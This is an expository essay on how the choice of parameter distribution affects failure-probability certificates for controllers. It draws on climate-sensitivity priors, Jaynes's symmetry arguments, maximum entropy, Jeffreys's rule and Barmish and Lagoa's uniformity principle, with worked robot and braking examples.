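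Annan and Hargreaves published their full criticism in *Climatic Change* in 2011. Curry (2011) reprints the abstract and summarizes the argument in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*. Many published estimates had given a sensitivity above 6 °C a probability of more than 5%. With priors that Annan and Hargreaves considered reasonable, the 95% limit was close to 4 °C. They also found that results from a uniform prior depend strongly on its upper limit. For example, a uniform prior from 1 to 10 °C gives a sensitivity above 6 °C a probability of 44%, and extending the prior to 20 °C raises this to 74%. Anyone who draws S uniformly therefore has to choose an upper limit, often with little basis for the choice.

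Annan and Hargreaves did not offer a rule to replace the one they attacked. Annan wrote in *uniform prior dead at last* (2009) that they did not believe the choice of prior has a simple solution, and he described their main alternative as hard to recommend. That seems right, and it matters for certificates too, because showing that the uniform draw is not neutral doesn't make the log-uniform draw neutral.

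### Sets of distributions

Perhaps a set of distributions can represent ignorance even if no single one can. Tomassini, Reichert and colleagues (2007), in *Robust Bayesian Uncertainty Analysis of Climate System Properties*, tried using a set of priors for a climate model with 12 uncertain parameters, using temperatures since 1861 and ocean heat measurements since 1955. They argued that a person who knows nothing about S also knows nothing about λ, yet uniform priors on the two conflict. With a prior uniform in S from 1 to 10 °C, the posterior probability that S is above 4.5 °C was 16%. With a prior uniform in λ, almost all of the posterior would have fallen between 1.5 and 4.5 °C.

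Tomassini and colleagues then drew two curves, a lower one based on expert opinion and an upper one that is flat, and included every prior whose shape fits between them after rescaling. This set contains the uniform prior and several that experts had supplied. Updating every prior in the set with the same data gave probabilities from 1% to 24% that S exceeds 4.5 °C. They cautioned that the exact ends of this range matter less than its width, which measures how much this probability depends on the prior.

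When someone doesn't know the distribution, a range of failure probabilities is more honest than a single number. In the friction example, if the set contains the draws that are uniform in μ, in log μ and in 1/μ, a certificate would list the braking controller's failure probability as 11% to 56%.

It is hard to decide which distributions belong in the set. Someone who knew only the range would have to include every distribution on it, and the failure probability could then be anything from 0 to 100%, unless the controller never fails or always does. A useful answer requires leaving some distributions out, and ignorance is no reason to do so. Tomassini and colleagues relied on expert opinion for their lower curve, and noted that suitable methods for eliciting such curves from experts did not yet exist. They also correctly described a prior uniform in λ as strongly informative about S, but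 a prior uniform in S is also strongly informative about λ.

Curry also objected to single distributions for S, in her case those of Annan and Hargreaves. In her view, climate scientists know too little about S to justify Bayesian probabilities, so the limit of 4 °C did not persuade her. She thought theories of imprecise probability, some of which give each claim a lower and an upper value, suit the problem far better. Her objection is stronger for S, where the models may be wrong, than for a load on a robot arm, where the physics is well understood and only the load's value is unknown.

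The field has not agreed on one prior. Lewis reports that uniform priors on S remained common after the Fourth Assessment Report, with expert priors as the main alternative. The IPCC's next report showed Forster and Gregory's result both ways. Lewis also found that Frame and colleagues had mistakenly used probability densities where their method needed likelihoods. Their published correction also fixed a mistake in the ocean data and raised their upper limit under a uniform prior from 11.6 to 14.5 °C, but according to Lewis, they did not withdraw the rule.

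In 2020, a large assessment that combined several lines of evidence used priors uniform in the individual feedbacks as its baseline and a prior uniform in S as an alternative. That year, Annan and Hargreaves wrote that the uniform prior on S has no principled basis, and that calling a uniform prior on λ "ignorant" would be just as wrong. They reran older estimates with three priors. Before any data are used, the probability of a sensitivity above 5 °C is 52% under their prior uniform in S, 4% under the one uniform in λ, and 50% under a half-Cauchy prior, which falls off slowly and so doesn't rule out high values. Researchers still choose a prior, but they now normally state it and show what happens under another.

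Climate scientists have an advantage over engineers who certify controllers, because each new measurement of the Earth is evidence about S. With enough data, the posteriors from different priors move closer together. Simulator tests provide no evidence about which loads the robot will meet, so running a million tests instead of 135 would not bring the robot arm's two violation probabilities, 4.4% and 14.6%, any closer together.

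### Coverage instead of belief

An engineer can accept all of this and reply that the uniform draw was never meant to express a belief about, say, how likely an icy road is. On this reading, the tests are spread evenly over the parameter space, and the certificate means that at least 95% of that space is safe. Some certificate authors describe the violation probability as a volume. The reply answers Annan's complaint that nobody holds the beliefs a uniform prior expresses.

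The cube factory problem applies to coverage too. If the factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, those with sides of up to 1 centimetre make up half of the space measured by side, but an eighth measured by volume. Coverage is a volume in the parameter space, so it depends on the parametrization just as a probability does. "95% of the space" has no definite meaning until the engineer specifies the quantity along each axis.

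Whether tests cover a range evenly depends on that choice too, because even spacing in one quantity can leave a large gap in another. Suppose an engineer can run only ten braking tests, all from 20 metres per second, on roads with friction coefficients μ between 0.1 and 1.0. If the tests are spaced evenly in μ, the braking distances at the two most slippery settings, 0.1 and 0.2, are 204 and 102 metres, with nothing tested in between, while those at 0.9 and 1.0 differ by just over 2 metres. If the tests are spaced evenly in 1/μ instead, neighbouring braking distances always differ by about 20 metres, but no test falls between μ = 0.5 and μ = 1.0, where most ordinary roads are.

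The choice of scale matters more when there are several parameters. Suppose there are three, each with a largest value ten times its smallest, and consider the region where all three are in the lower half of their logarithmic scales. Of 135 tests drawn uniformly in the parameters themselves, about two land in this region. A log-uniform draw would put an eighth of the tests there, about 17, and a draw uniform in the three reciprocals would put about 59 there. If the parameters are a robot's load, friction and motor strength, an engineer who reports "135 tests spread evenly over the parameter box" may have tried only two cases that combine a light load, low friction and weak motors.

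Coverage is still a sensible aim when the purpose is to find faults. If the controller fails a test at μ = 0.15, it fails on that road whatever distribution produced the test, and the engineer can start repairing the controller. A uniform draw is an acceptable way to search, although a search that also tries log-uniform draws will reach some faults sooner. The parametrization becomes a problem when no test fails and the engineer wants to use that result to estimate how often the controller will fail.

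A claim of complete coverage doesn't depend on the parametrization, but it needs a proof about the untested values, which a scenario certificate does not contain. Suppose the braking car stops at least 5 metres short of the obstacle in every test, and the engineer proves that the margin at any untested value differs by less than 5 metres from the margin at the nearest tested one. The car then stops in time at the untested values too, whether the tests are evenly spaced in μ, log μ or 1/μ. The spacing affects only how many tests the proof requires.

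## Whether symmetry or information can fix the parameter

A parameter's range alone does not determine its distribution, but several formal rules are meant to do so. Jaynes's method uses symmetries, which are changes to a problem that leave everything we know about it the same. The maximum entropy principle selects the distribution that adds the least information to what we know. Jeffreys's rule assigns probability according to how well measurements can distinguish the parameter's values. All three can supply priors for Bayes' theorem, but a tester could also draw simulator parameters from the resulting distributions. If one of these rules worked for mass or friction, a certificate could cite the rule, and nobody would have to defend a choice of parameter.

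### Symmetry and the chord

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, started from a requirement that is hard to dispute: if we have the same information about two problems, we should assign the same probabilities in both. The principle of indifference compares events within one problem, but Jaynes compared whole problems because he thought our intuition about equally likely events was unreliable. If a change, such as a new unit of measurement, turns a problem into another about which we have the same information, the distribution must stay the same. These changes form a transformation group, and in favourable cases only one distribution is unchanged by all of them.

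In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) applied this to Bertrand's chord problem, for which different uniform draws give probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4. He pictured someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. Bertrand's question doesn't specify which way the observer faces, how large the circle is or exactly where it lies, so Jaynes required an answer that doesn't depend on any of these. Let R be the circle's radius and r the distance from its centre to the chord's midpoint.

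- Rotation: the probability density of the midpoint can depend only on r, not on the direction.
- Scale: draw a smaller circle with the same centre. A straw that crosses it makes a chord in both circles, with the same midpoint. For the same rule to hold in both, the chance that the midpoint lies within a distance r of the centre must be (r/R)^q for some positive number q. Joining two random points on the circle, which gave 1/3, doesn't fit this form.
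- Translation: move the circle slightly sideways. The same straws now make chords with different midpoints, and the rule holds in both positions only if q = 1.

A chord is longer than the triangle's side if its midpoint lies within R/2 of the centre, so the probability is (1/2)^q, which is 1/2 when q = 1. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a circle five inches across, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses agreed with the prediction.

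*Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* names Jaynes as a main contender among those who argue that the question was complete as posed. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, showed that the same symmetries also lead to Bertrand's other answers. With Jaynes's straws, moving the circle leaves the line in place but changes the chord's midpoint. Suppose instead that each straw has a dart through it, and the dart lands at the chord's midpoint. Moving the circle then leaves the midpoint in place but changes the chord. Requiring that the move make no difference now gives q = 2 and a probability of 1/4.

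To get 1/3, Drory stood a stick upright at a random point on the circumference and let it fall. In 700 attempts it fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords (34%) were longer than the triangle's side. Rotation, scale and translation invariance hold here too, but they lead to different equations because the stick always starts on the circle.

Drory's objection shows that symmetry alone cannot answer Bertrand's question, because someone must first choose how to produce the chord. The objection does not affect Jaynes's prediction about straws, and Drory agrees that symmetry is a good way to calculate a distribution once the procedure is known. For the robot at the centre of a circular hall, the engineer therefore has to find out how people walk. If their routes take no account of the hall, as if it were a circle painted on a large public square, they correspond to Jaynes's straws,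 and half of them are longer than 87% of the diameter. If the hall has doors all the way round and people choose their entrance and exit independently, a third of the routes are longer than that.

Jaynes did not see how to apply his method unambiguously to the wine and water problem. He suggested that the problem leaves so much open that no distribution can satisfy all the resulting symmetries.

### What a change of units can and cannot select

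The best-known product of Jaynes's method is the density 1/θ, which is the log-uniform draw. Suppose two people know nothing about a positive quantity, and one measures it in kilograms while the other uses grams. If θ is the value in kilograms, the value in grams is cθ with c = 1,000. Let f be the first person's density and g the second's. They are describing the same object, so the change-of-variables formula gives f(θ) = c · g(cθ). They are also equally ignorant, so Jaynes requires f and g to be the same function:

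f(θ) = c · f(cθ) for every positive c.

Setting θ = 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c, so the density must be proportional to 1/θ. Jaynes derived the same form for a rate constant, using two observers whose watches run at different speeds.

The log-uniform density gives every doubling the same weight, and there are infinitely many doublings between zero and infinity, so its total weight is infinite. To draw from it, a tester has to add a lower and an upper bound. But the bounds have units too, and they change along with the parameter. A range of 1 to 10 kilograms is a range of 1,000 to 10,000 grams, and a uniform draw over either gives the same distribution of loads. The same is true of a log-uniform draw and of a draw uniform in 1/mass, so a change of units gives no reason to prefer any of the three.

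We could also require the rule to be consistent when the range narrows. Suppose the engineer learns that the loads lie between 2 and 8 kilograms. Discarding the draws outside this range should give the same distribution as applying the rule to the new range. The rule must then use the same function on every range, rescaled so that the total probability is 1. If the rule must also not depend on the units, that function has to be a power of θ. The exponent is still free, as it was in the chord problem before Jaynes required the answer to stay the same when the circle moves. Exponents of 0 (the uniform draw), −1 (the log-uniform draw) and −2 (the draw uniform in 1/θ) all meet both requirements.

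We can single out the log-uniform draw only by assuming that doubling every load changes nothing we know, even though the bounds stay fixed. Someone who knows the bounds can't assume this, because doubling a load of 6 kilograms takes it out of the range. Within the range, the assumption means that loads of 1 to 2 kilograms are as common as loads of 5 to 10. This may be true of a particular warehouse, but being able to convert kilograms to grams is no evidence for it.

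The statistician Harold Jeffreys gave a better argument for the log-uniform draw. According to Jaynes, Jeffreys favoured the density 1/θ for positive quantities because it keeps the same form if we replace θ by any power of θ. No other power-law density has this property. An engineer therefore gets the same log-uniform draw whether the parameter is mass or 1/mass, or the side of a cube or its volume.

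This makes the log-uniform draw neutral between powers of the parameter, but not between all the ways of describing it. Suppose the arm's gripper weighs 2 kilograms, so the motors move a total of 3 to 12 kilograms. A log-uniform draw of the total mass gives a load below 1.4 kilograms with probability ln(3.4/3)/ln 4, or 9.0%, compared with 14.6% for a log-uniform draw of the load alone. Jaynes thought Jeffreys's requirement was a step in the right direction but noted that it can't extend to all changes of parameter.

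The argument from units does not apply to friction coefficients, because a ratio of two forces has the same value in any units. The argument from powers still applies, since it requires only that μ, 1/μ and the square root of μ be treated alike. But braking distance on a road with a 5% downhill grade is proportional to 1/(μ − 0.05), which is not a power of μ. A log-uniform draw of that distance gives a 37% probability that μ is below 0.2, compared with 30% for a log-uniform draw of μ.

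For a parameter that is itself a probability, such as the rate at which a network loses packets, Jaynes used a different group. He imagined a population whose members hold different beliefs about the probability θ of a success. Everyone receives the same new evidence, which multiplies each person's odds, θ/(1 − θ), by the same factor. If the population is in total confusion, he argued, the spread of beliefs should be the same afterwards. This requires a density proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is uniform in the logarithm of the odds. For loss rates restricted to between 1% and 50%, a draw from this density is below 5% with probability 36%, compared with 8% for a uniform draw.

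Jaynes still thought the uniform draw was appropriate here for someone who already knows that both success and failure are physically possible. So his method gives two answers for the same parameter, depending on whether the user knows this, and many engineers would not think to mention it. Fixed limits also cause the same trouble as before, because multiplying the odds moves the limits.

### Directions and orientations

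Symmetry succeeds when the transformations leave the whole set of possibilities unchanged. Rotating a sphere moves the points on it, but the sphere as a whole stays the same. The set of directions has no endpoints to shift, so knowing the full range doesn't conflict with the symmetry.

Suppose a robot arm has to catch a tumbling satellite, and we have no reason to expect the satellite's long axis to point one way more than another. Any small patch of the sphere of directions can be rotated onto any other patch of the same size and shape, so the two must have equal probability. The only distribution that satisfies this makes probability proportional to area.

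Drawing latitude and longitude uniformly does not distribute points uniformly over a sphere's area. Lines of longitude converge toward the poles, so a band of latitude there covers less area than an equally wide band at the equator but gets as many draws on average. Latitudes within 30° of either pole span 60 of the 180 degrees, so they get 33% of the draws, but they cover only 1 − cos 30°, or 13%, of the sphere's area.

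Suppose the arm misses whenever the satellite's axis lies within 30° of the direction of approach, whether it points towards the arm or away from it. Drawing latitude uniformly gives a violation probability of 33% if the tester has placed the poles along that direction, and about 9% if the poles are at right angles to it. The rotation-invariant draw gives 13% wherever the poles are. A tester can produce this draw by sampling the longitude uniformly and the sine of the latitude uniformly between −1 and 1.

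An object's full orientation also includes its rotation about its own axis. Simulators often describe orientation by yaw, pitch and roll, and drawing all three uniformly makes the same mistake as drawing latitude uniformly. The fix is to draw yaw and roll uniformly over a full turn and the sine of the pitch uniformly between −1 and 1. A robot's heading on a flat floor is a single angle, and a uniform draw over 360° is already invariant under rotation.

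Even here, a tester can reintroduce the ambiguity by fixing the longitude and varying only the latitude from pole to pole. Drawing the latitude uniformly, which seems natural for an angle, puts 33% of the tests within 30° of a pole. Drawing uniformly from the whole sphere and keeping only the cases with almost exactly the chosen longitude puts 13% there. This conflict, called the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, arises because the chosen half-circle has zero probability under the distribution on the sphere, which therefore doesn't determine a distribution along the half-circle without a further choice.

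The sphere's symmetry is also not evidence about the objects a robot will meet. Gravity gives most of them a preferred orientation, and mugs on a kitchen table are nearly always upright. The invariant draw suits the satellite because we know of no direction that its tumbling favours, but for mugs it would put only 0.8% of the tests within 10° of upright.

### Maximum entropy

Under the maximum entropy principle, we choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that agree with the known facts, such as an average. For a finite list of cases with probabilities pᵢ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is highest when all the cases are equally likely and falls as the probability becomes more concentrated.

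Maximum entropy works well if the cases are given. In Jaynes's example, an impurity atom can occupy any of n sites in a crystal, and X-ray experiments have shown a moderate preference for some sites. The maximum entropy distribution matches the measured preference and is otherwise as even as possible. If we knew nothing about the preference, it would give every site probability 1/n.

The obvious formula for the entropy of a continuous parameter is −∫ p log p dθ, but its value depends on the parametrization. For a load between 1 and 10 kilograms, the uniform distribution has an entropy of 2.20 in terms of mass, and the log-uniform distribution has 1.99. In terms of log-mass, the same two distributions have entropies of 0.64 and 0.83, so the order reverses. An engineer who maximizes entropy therefore gets the distribution that is uniform in whichever quantity they used to describe the load.

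Jaynes knew this and derived the continuous formula properly, as the limit of a list of cases that become more and more numerous. The result is

H = −∫ p(θ) log( p(θ)/m(θ) ) dθ,

where m, the base measure, describes how densely the cases lie along the θ-axis in the limit. Both p and m change in the same way under a reparametrization, so H no longer depends on the parametrization. But somebody has to supply m. If the cases are masses one gram apart, m is constant. If they are masses that each exceed the last by 1%, m is proportional to 1/θ.

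When we know only the parameter's range, H is highest when p is proportional to m, so maximum entropy returns the base measure, scaled to a total probability of 1. An engineer who uses maximum entropy to justify a uniform draw has therefore already assumed that equal intervals of that parameter contain equally many cases. Jaynes writes that the ambiguity in choosing m is "just the ancient one which has always plagued Bayesian statistics". He hoped to obtain m from transformation groups, but for a load with fixed bounds, they again leave the exponent free.

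The principle is more useful when we know something besides the range. Suppose shipping records show that the average load is 3 kilograms. The maximum entropy distribution is then proportional to the base measure times e^(−λθ), with λ chosen to give that average. The table shows the probability that the arm drops its load, which happens when the load is below 1.4 kilograms.

| Base measure uniform in | Range only | Range and an average of 3 kg |
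|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4.4% | 17.3% |
| Log-mass | 14.6% | 21.7% |
| 1/mass | 31.7% | 26.8% |

When only the range is known, the highest figure is about seven times the lowest. Adding one average reduces the ratio to about 1.5. All three draws in the last column exceed a violation bound of 5%, including the one that began as a uniform draw of mass. Looking up the records brought the answers closer together and was more useful than any choice of base measure.

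### Jeffreys's rule

Jeffreys (1946), in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*, proposed a rule that gives the same distribution under every parametrization. The rule requires a model of how measurements depend on the parameter.

Let f(x | θ) be the probability density of a measurement x when the parameter is θ. The Fisher information is

I(θ) = E[ ( ∂ log f(x | θ)/∂θ )² ],

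where E is the average over the measurements that θ would produce. It is large where a small change in θ noticeably changes what we would measure. Jeffreys's rule makes the density of θ proportional to √I(θ).

Duke University's *The Jeffreys Prior*, a set of lecture notes, proves the invariance in a few lines. Let φ = h(θ) be a reparametrization. By the chain rule, the derivative of log f with respect to θ is h′(θ) times its derivative with respect to φ. Squaring and averaging gives

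I(θ) = h′(θ)² · I(φ), and therefore √I(θ) = |h′(θ)| · √I(φ).

The factor |h′(θ)| is the one in the change-of-variables formula, so applying Jeffreys's rule to φ and converting the result to θ gives the same distribution as applying the rule to θ directly. The rule "take it uniform" lacks this property, which is why the choice between mass and log-mass mattered. Under Jeffreys's rule, two engineers who agree on the measurement will sample roads from the same distribution, even if one uses μ and the other uses log μ or 1/μ.

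What the rule selects in the friction example depends on the measurement. Suppose we learn about friction by measuring a quantity y(μ) with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation σ is constant. Then

log f = −(x − y(μ))²/(2σ²) + constant,

and its derivative with respect to μ is (x − y) · y′(μ)/σ². The average of (x − y)² is σ², so I(μ) = y′(μ)²/σ², and the density is proportional to |y′(μ)|. This is a uniform draw of y, the quantity that the instrument measures.

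If the instrument is a tape measure and y is the braking distance, which is proportional to 1/μ, Jeffreys's rule gives a uniform draw of 1/μ. If the instrument measures friction directly with a constant error, the rule gives a uniform draw of μ.

If the error in the braking distance y is proportional to y, with σ = ky, both the mean and the spread of the measurement depend on y. For a normal distribution, the information about y is then (1/k² + 2)/y². Its square root is proportional to 1/y, so the draw is log-uniform in braking distance and hence in μ. The table gives the probability of drawing a road with μ below 0.2, where the braking controller fails, for these instruments and two variations. All distances are for braking from 20 metres per second.

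| Measurement | Draw that the rule selects | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Friction, constant error | Uniform in μ | 11% |
| Braking distance, error proportional to distance | Log-uniform in μ | 30% |
| Braking distance, independent errors of 1 metre and 2% | Between the rows above and below | 38% |
| Braking distance, constant error | Uniform in 1/μ | 56% |
| Braking distance on a 5% downhill grade, constant error | Uniform in 1/(μ − 0.05) | 70% |

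The engineer now has to choose a sensor and a test track instead of a parameter, and the failure probability varies just as much. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) also notes that the distribution depends on which experiment one plans to perform. Repeating the same experiment doesn't change the distribution, because n repetitions multiply the information by the same factor, n, at every value of the parameter.

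It isn't clear which experiment to use for a scenario certificate. The simulator draws μ and records it exactly, so nobody estimates friction from noisy data. An engineer could choose measurement by the car's own sensors, but the certificate doesn't otherwise depend on them, and a better friction sensor would not change which roads the car encounters.

Roughly speaking, Jeffreys's rule gives equal weight to cases that can be distinguished by measurement. With a constant error of 1 metre, braking distances between 20 and 204 metres contain about 184 steps of one standard deviation. Of these, 102 correspond to roads with μ below 0.2, which gives the 56%, so the tape measure can be used to distinguish more grades of slippery road than of good road. The 56% doesn't measure how often the car will drive on ice or how badly anyone would be hurt in a crash there, so a customer would be wrong to read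 it as a share of journeys or of expected damage.

Jeffreys's rule is better suited to estimation, its original purpose. Someone estimating friction from braking tests has a real sensor to base the rule on, and enough data will correct a poor prior, as with climate sensitivity.

### Several parameters

With several parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix with one row and one column for each parameter, and Jeffreys's rule uses the square root of its determinant. The rule is still invariant, but it can have strange effects.

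Suppose a robot has n position sensors, each with its own unknown constant offset, and all share an unknown noise level σ. According to *Variance prior forms for high-dimensional Bayesian variable selection* (2018), Jeffreys's rule gives a prior density proportional to 1/σ^(n+1) for n unknown means (here, the offsets) and one σ. If σ lies between 1 and 10 millimetres, the probability that it is below 2 millimetres is 56% with one sensor and 99.9% with ten. Adding sensors therefore makes a high noise level very unlikely before any data are collected. The paper compares this prior to a record of n earlier observations with no scatter, and reports that Jeffreys himself had concerns about using the rule with many parameters.

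Statisticians developed reference priors partly to avoid this. A reference prior aims to let the data contribute as much information as possible, and it treats the parameter of interest separately from the others. According to Duke University, a reference prior for one normal distribution with unknown mean and variance is proportional to 1/σ², as a density in the variance, whereas Jeffreys's rule gives 1/σ³. As densities in σ, these are 1/σ and 1/σ². Jaynes obtained the 1/σ prior from symmetry, and under it the noise level has a 30% chance of being below 2 millimetres.

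Particle physicists have also taken up reference priors. *Practical Statistics for the LHC* (2015), a guide to data analysis at the Large Hadron Collider, warns that the alternative, Jeffreys's prior, "does not behave well in multidimensional problems". *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) treats Jeffreys's rule as the reference choice for inference about all the parameters jointly, but considers a reference prior more reliable if only some of them are of interest.

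An analyst who uses a reference prior for a certificate still has to choose a measurement, because reference priors are also calculated from the Fisher information. The analyst now has to say which parameters matter most as well. For a single parameter in a regular problem, the reference prior is the Jeffreys prior, so the failure probabilities in the friction table do not change.

Jeffreys's rule works less well when many parameters have almost no visible effect. In *Far from Asymptopia*, Abbott and Machta (2022) studied this with a model resembling a radioactive sample, in which several substances decay at unknown rates and only their total is visible. They compared versions with 1 to 26 unknown rates, keeping the same 26 observation times and the same noise. With three rates, the estimates based on Jeffreys's rule fitted the data reasonably well. With 26, they were more than 20 standard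 deviations away from the data, and the observations supplied less than one bit of information about the parameters, where one bit is the most that a yes-or-no answer can supply.

Their explanation uses a long cone. Its length represents the one measurable quantity, and its width represents combinations of parameters whose effects are too small to detect. Jeffreys's rule spreads probability evenly over the cone's volume, so the thick end gets most of it, and the undetectable combinations determine the distribution of the measurable quantity. With one measurable direction and 25 undetectable ones, the density along the length grows as the 25th power of the distance from the tip, and half of all draws fall in the last 2.6% of the length.

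Abbott and Machta studied estimation, but the concentration would also spoil a test programme. They drew a million parameter combinations by Jeffreys's rule for the model with 26 rates, and all the predictions fell in one small region. A tester who sampled a simulator this way might run a million tests and see practically the same behaviour in each. Robot simulators could plausibly have this problem. Baik and Lee, for instance, randomized about forty quantities, many of which may hardly affect a given task.

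Abbott and Machta propose choosing the distribution that maximizes the information we expect to gain from the planned amount of data. This removes the bias in their examples, and adding parameters with no visible effect hardly changes the distribution. With unlimited data the distribution approaches Jeffreys's, but getting close can require an absurd amount of data. They point out that some combinations of parameters in scientific models matter 10⁻¹⁰ times as much as the most important one, and detecting these would take about 10²⁰ repetitions of the experiment.

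As a sampling distribution for a certificate, their alternative has two drawbacks. It depends on the planned number of measurements, so planning to collect more data could change the same controller's violation probability. It also usually places all its probability on separate points, many of them at extreme parameter values when data are scarce. A controller that worked at those points but failed everywhere between them would have a violation probability of zero.

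## When uniform sampling is the worst case

An engineer can also defend uniform sampling without appealing to ignorance or the principle of indifference. They can argue that the real parameter distribution belongs to a class in which no distribution gives the controller a lower chance of success than the uniform one. If that is right, a violation bound from uniform tests holds for every distribution in the class, so the engineer doesn't need to know which one is real.

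Barmish and Lagoa (1997) proved a result of this kind, the uniformity principle, in *The uniform distribution*. In a survey, *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, Lagoa and Barmish (2002) wrote that the principle gives a solid rationale to the folk theorem "When in doubt, use the uniform distribution."

### Why the uniform draw is the worst in its class

The class comes from manufacturing. Lagoa and Barmish describe a capacitor with a nominal value of 50 microfarads and an actual value anywhere between 30 and 70. The factory aims at 50, misses high as often as low, and makes large errors less often than small ones. Written as conditions on each parameter's deviation q from its nominal value, which can lie between −r and r, this becomes:

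- The deviations of different parameters are independent.
- Each density is symmetric, so q and −q are equally likely.
- Each density is non-increasing, which means that it never rises as q moves away from zero.

The class includes the uniform distribution, a bell curve cut off at the limits, and the distribution for a factory that always hits the nominal value.

The good set consists of the parameter values outside the failure set. The uniformity principle applies if the good set is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and symmetric (if it contains q, it also contains −q). Then no distribution in the class gives the good set a lower probability than the uniform distribution over the full range does.

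To prove this for one parameter, let the good set be the interval from −c to c. A uniform draw between −t and t lands in it with probability c/t, or with certainty if t is smaller than c. This probability is lowest, at c/r, when t takes its largest value, r. The graph of any other density in the class can be cut into thin horizontal layers. Because the graph is symmetric and falls away from the centre, each layer is a rectangle over some interval from −t to t. Drawing from the density is the same as picking a layer at random and then drawing uniformly across it. A draw from any layer succeeds with probability at least c/r, so a draw from the density does too. For example, if the good set covers the middle 90% of the range, the uniform draw succeeds 90% of the time, while a triangular density with its peak at the nominal value succeeds 99% of the time.

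With several parameters, the argument applies to one at a time. If the good set is convex and symmetric about the nominal values, averaging over the other parameters gives a success probability that is highest at the nominal value and never rises with distance from it. Drawing the parameter from a wider spread therefore cannot raise the average success probability.

If the conditions hold, a scenario certificate based on 135 uniform tests with no violations supports a 5% violation bound for every distribution in the class. The confidence is still 99.9%, and the bound doesn't need the extra factor from the density-ratio rule.

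However, the tests can't confirm the conditions. Bai, Tempo and Fu (1998), in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, objected that good sets and failure sets are generally not convex and symmetric. This is a serious problem for a neural network, whose failure set could have almost any shape.

### Good sets with other shapes

Later results relax the condition on shape. Lagoa and Barmish call a good set unirectangular if, for every point in it, the whole box between that point and the nominal point is also good. For these sets, the uniform draw is again the worst in the class. The set may be lopsided or full of notches, as long as moving any parameter closer to its nominal value never turns a success into a failure. An engineer can sometimes justify this condition from physics. With one parameter, the condition only requires the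 good set to be an interval that contains the nominal value.

Another version drops the independence assumption and instead assumes that the density depends only on distance from the nominal point and never increases with that distance. The good set then only has to contain the straight line segment from the nominal point to each of its points. But to combine kilograms and friction coefficients into one distance, the engineer has to choose how to scale them relative to each other.

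If the good set is convex but not symmetric, the engineer can replace it with a smaller set that is both, by counting a case as good only if its reflection through the nominal point is also good. Lagoa and Barmish did this for four blocks connected by springs and dampers, with eight uncertain parameters between 0.8 and 2.2. The uniform probability of the smaller set was about 0.99. From this they conclude that the worst success probability in the class lies between 0.99 and 0.995, so using the smaller set underestimated it by at most about 0.005.

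Shapiro (2004) extended the principle from pass-or-fail results to average scores. The extension requires that the score be the same at q and −q, and that the points scoring above any given level form a convex set.

The best demonstration of these methods concerns the stability of a control system described by the polynomial

p(s) = (s + 1)¹²(s² + 0.002s + 1) + q₁ + q₂s + … + q₁₂s¹¹.

The system is stable if every root has a negative real part. With all twelve errors at zero, it is barely stable, because two roots have a real part of −0.001. Kharitonov's theorem, which tests stability for a box of coefficients by checking four polynomials, guarantees stability as long as every error is smaller than 0.021 in size. Lagoa and Barmish allowed errors of up to 0.03, about 40% more, and asked how much risk this adds.

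A plain uniform simulation with 100,000 draws gave a stability probability of 0.99951, but that figure applies only to the uniform distribution. Replacing the set of stable polynomials with a convex, symmetric set inside it extends the analysis to the whole class. A million uniform draws gave this smaller set a probability of 0.9969, so the system is stable with at least that probability under every distribution in the class. The method for unirectangular sets used Kharitonov's theorem to check the entire box between the nominal point and each of 100,000 draws, and 99.936% of the boxes were stable throughout.

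Covering every distribution in the class, instead of the uniform one alone, raises the estimated risk only from 0.049% to 0.064%. This small increase depends on a theorem that can check a whole box at once. An engineer who can only simulate a controller has no such theorem, because each simulation checks a single point.

### Failures close to the nominal value

When the good set has the wrong shape, the uniform draw may not be the worst in the class. By the truncation principle, also from the 1997 paper, the lowest success probability in the class for any good set is the lowest among truncated uniform distributions. These draw each parameter uniformly from an interval centred on its nominal value, which can be the full range, a shorter interval, or the nominal value alone. The principle holds because, as before, every density in the class is a mixture of truncated uniform distributions.

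The delivery robot from earlier fails only when the floor's friction coefficient is below 0.2 and the load weighs more than 5 kilograms, which has a probability of 5.6% when both are drawn uniformly. The nominal values are the midpoints of the two ranges, a friction coefficient of 0.55 and a load of 5.05 kilograms. If every load weighs exactly 5.05 kilograms and friction is still drawn uniformly, the robot fails whenever friction is below 0.2, which has a probability of 11.1%. Removing the variation in load therefore roughly doubles the failure probability, and this more precise distribution is the worst in the class.

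Zhang, Lagoa and Barmish (1998), in *Probabilistic robustness*, set out to show that such cases occur in physical systems as well as on paper. The survey gives the details of their circuit. Two capacitors are uncertain, one between 0.755 and 1.695 microfarads and the other between 0.75 and 4.55, and the output must never exceed 96.3 volts after a sudden change at the input. Under a uniform draw over both ranges, the circuit meets this requirement with probability 0.691. A search over truncated draws found a worst case of about 0.486, with the first capacitor within 0.17 microfarads of its midpoint and the second within 0.275. The full ranges extend 0.47 and 1.9 microfarads from the midpoints. (The survey also prints half-widths that don't match its ranges, so the exact figures call for some caution.)

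The uniform draw gives an estimated failure rate of 31%, but a factory with tighter tolerances could have a rate of 51%. The nominal circuit must work, because otherwise a factory that hit the nominal values exactly would never succeed and would be the worst case. But failures begin close to the nominal values, where a wide draw puts few of its samples.

The same can happen in an example from Bai and colleagues. They tested a polynomial with four parameters, each between −0.5 and 0.5, and found it stable at all 4,603 uniform draws. One of its roots is −(100q₁ − 1)², which reaches zero at q₁ = 0.01, very close to the nominal value. Suppose a customer wants disturbances to die out reasonably fast, and so requires this root to be below −0.01. The system then fails for q₁ between 0.009 and 0.011. That interval contains 0.2% of uniform draws over the full range, but 9% of uniform draws between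 −0.011 and 0.011.

With two parameters, a computer can find the worst truncation by trying a grid of interval lengths, but with many parameters the grid becomes too large. Simulating a few draws from narrower intervals still takes little compute, and a single run at the nominal point takes even less. If the controller fails there, no guarantee for the class is possible.

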